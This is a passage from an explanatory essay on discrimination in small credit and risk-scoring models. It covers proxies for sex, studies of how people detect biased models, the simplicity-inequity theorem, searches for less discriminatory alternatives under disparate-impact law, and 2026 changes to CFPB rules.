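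Diagrams allowed wider ranges than scores, and all of their ranges in the table include zero. On the COMPAS data, a four-node diagram in the 1% set could predict reoffending 10 points less often for African-Americans than for others. But these diagrams were not small in the way a score is, because each node tested a weighted sum of the features and could reproduce any of the scores on its own. The wider ranges therefore come at least partly from these weighted sums, and the study does not show whether diagrams that test one feature per node would also allow wider ranges than scores.

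A company could misuse such results in court. It could choose a limit of nine coefficients, prove that no score within the limit treats women equally, and call the gap a business necessity. Someone challenging the company would need to ask why it chose that limit.

### Direct use of sex, and proxies for it

The credit table gives 2 points for being female, so it flags a woman with the two large payment delays and no other listed feature, but not a man with the same record. Anyone who reads the table can see this, and Langlade and colleagues present it as an example of how a readable model helps people detect discrimination. In the training data, the table flagged women at a rate 4.6 percentage points higher than men.

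A table can also put women at a disadvantage without mentioning sex. Suppose the lender replaces the line for sex with 2 points for part-time work, and 40% of women but 10% of men work part-time. The new line adds 0.8 points to the average woman's score and 0.2 to the average man's. Part-time work is then a proxy for sex, because it carries information about which group a client belongs to. A reader sees the 2 points but not the two percentages, which come from data about the clients. Part-time work may also help to predict default for both sexes, so even a reader who suspects a proxy cannot tell from the table whether the line is justified.

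In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Goyal, Baumler and colleagues tested whether people notice proxies. They asked 350 people to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a logistic regression. The researchers had added an artificial feature to real loan records so that the model would be biased against women. Some participants saw this feature as the applicant's gender, and others saw it as the applicant's college, which could be a women's college. In the first ten cases, the model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

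Some participants also saw a bar for each displayed feature, calculated from the model's actual weights. When the model used gender directly, people who saw the bars were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair. When it used the college, the bars made no significant difference to whether people recognised the unfairness. In both cases, people who saw the bars predicted on-time repayment for fewer women than the other participants did, so their decisions were less equal even when they had noticed the bias. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the bars may have helped people rationalise the model's predictions.

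The researchers told some participants that the model favoured men and showed them which colleges were associated with women. With this information, people who saw the bars recognised the unfairness more often and made more favourable predictions for women. People who did not see the bars also became more aware of the bias, but their decisions did not become significantly more equal. The participants were lay people who saw explanations of individual cases instead of the whole formula, so a trained auditor might do better, but would still need to know which features are associated with sex.

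### Why leaving out information can hurt a disadvantaged group

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, give a theoretical reason to expect unfairness when a model uses few features. They assume that a person's true qualification depends on their features and not on their group, but that fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features that go with high qualification. A simple rule combines people who differ in features it ignores and assigns them all their average qualification.

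One of their examples is a college that stops reading application essays. Suppose it has 90 places and 200 applicants with equal grades, half of them from a disadvantaged group. Sixty advantaged and 30 disadvantaged applicants wrote strong essays. In both groups, 90% of students with strong essays would graduate and 50% of those with weak ones.

| Admission rule | Expected to graduate | Places for the disadvantaged group |
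|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and draw lots | 68% | 50% |
| Ignore essays and prefer the advantaged group | 74% | 0% |
| First admit disadvantaged applicants with strong essays, then draw lots | 73% | 61% |
| Read every essay and admit the strong ones | 90% | 33% |

If the college reads every essay, knowing an applicant's group does not improve its predictions. If it ignores the essays, membership in the disadvantaged group predicts a weaker essay, and the college can raise its graduation rate by discriminating. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this incentive arises for every rule that ignores group membership and lumps together people with different qualifications.

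They also prove that some more complex rule always improves on a simple one in both respects. In the example, admitting disadvantaged applicants with strong essays before anyone else raises both the graduation rate and the disadvantaged group's share of places compared with a lottery. But greater accuracy does not always make a rule fairer. Reading every essay gives the best graduation rate but leaves the disadvantaged group with fewer places than the lottery.

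The general theorem covers scores and decision diagrams that ignore group membership, provided they rank people by the average outcome of everyone with the same result. But it assumes that the true value of every combination of features is known, and that the disadvantaged group becomes steadily rarer as this value rises. With 500 training cases, a program might not find the better rule, because splitting people into more categories leaves fewer cases in each. The better rule in the example also treats the two groups differently, which may be illegal if the groups are defined by race or sex. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that a group can also be defined by geography or schooling, which colleges often deliberately consider.

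### Exact audits and less discriminatory alternatives

Defenders of small models can reply that the models' structure makes such problems measurable. Vidal and Ferry argue that exact optimisation offers guarantees that heuristic methods cannot easily match, although it remains difficult for large models and datasets. An auditor of a small score can sometimes prove that no other score of the same size is as accurate and has a smaller gap. For a large neural network, the auditor can usually only train more versions and see whether one is better.

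This matters under the American doctrine of disparate impact, which applies to rules that look neutral but affect groups differently. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes the usual three steps in court. First, the plaintiff shows that a rule affects a protected group differently. The company then shows that the rule serves a legitimate business need. Finally, the plaintiff may present a less discriminatory alternative that meets the same need. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that companies should have to make a reasonable search for such alternatives themselves, because a rule is hardly "necessary" if the company could easily have found an equally accurate one with less effect on the group.

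Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, built an exact search for linear lending models. They used a mixed-integer program to look for a model with a smaller gap, with limits on false positives and false negatives to represent the lender's business needs. On consumer-finance data, they found that ordinary lending models can discriminate unnecessarily.

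An alternative that looks better on past data may still be useless. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe a rule that approves exactly the applicants in the lender's old data who repaid, and everyone who has applied since. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap between groups on the new data, but no lender could use it. They conclude that courts must judge how an alternative would perform on future applicants, and that this is easier when the alternative and the lender's model are of the same kind. A six-line score has an advantage here because it is too small to memorise individual applicants.

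Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard in general, but that a program with full information about the population can get close to it efficiently. They also tried a simple search on the income data, retraining a model on 100 random resamples and choosing the version with the smallest gap on separate data. On further test data, the search reduced the gap by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and about 1 for random forests. It made no significant difference on a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny.

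A company that searches by retraining needs to know when to stop. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) developed a method for calculating an upper limit, which holds with high probability, on the expected gain from training one more model. In their tests on credit and housing data, each additional model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. The method also works for black boxes, so a documented search doesn't require a small model. But the guarantee covers only further runs of the same training procedure, and different features or a different kind of model might still do better.

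Exact searches are similarly limited, because a proof about scores with nine coefficients does not apply to scores with 15. On the credit data, the larger scores could avoid the gap against women. A lender that publishes a small score could therefore also publish the range of gaps for somewhat larger models, so that readers can see how the size limit affects each group.

*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews, found that American lenders share a minimum set of anti-discrimination practices that are largely absent in other industries, but vary widely in how they test models and look for alternatives.

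Legal pressure on lenders has also weakened. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act with effect from 21 July 2026. The rules had recognised it since 1977, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* notes. A former bureau official said in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* that courts might reject the change. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that mortgage lenders still face such claims under the Fair Housing Act and that state laws are unaffected, so the change matters most for products such as credit cards and car loans. An American credit-card lender is still barred from giving points for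 being female, but a customer may now have to rely on state law to challenge a score that contains an unintended proxy for sex.
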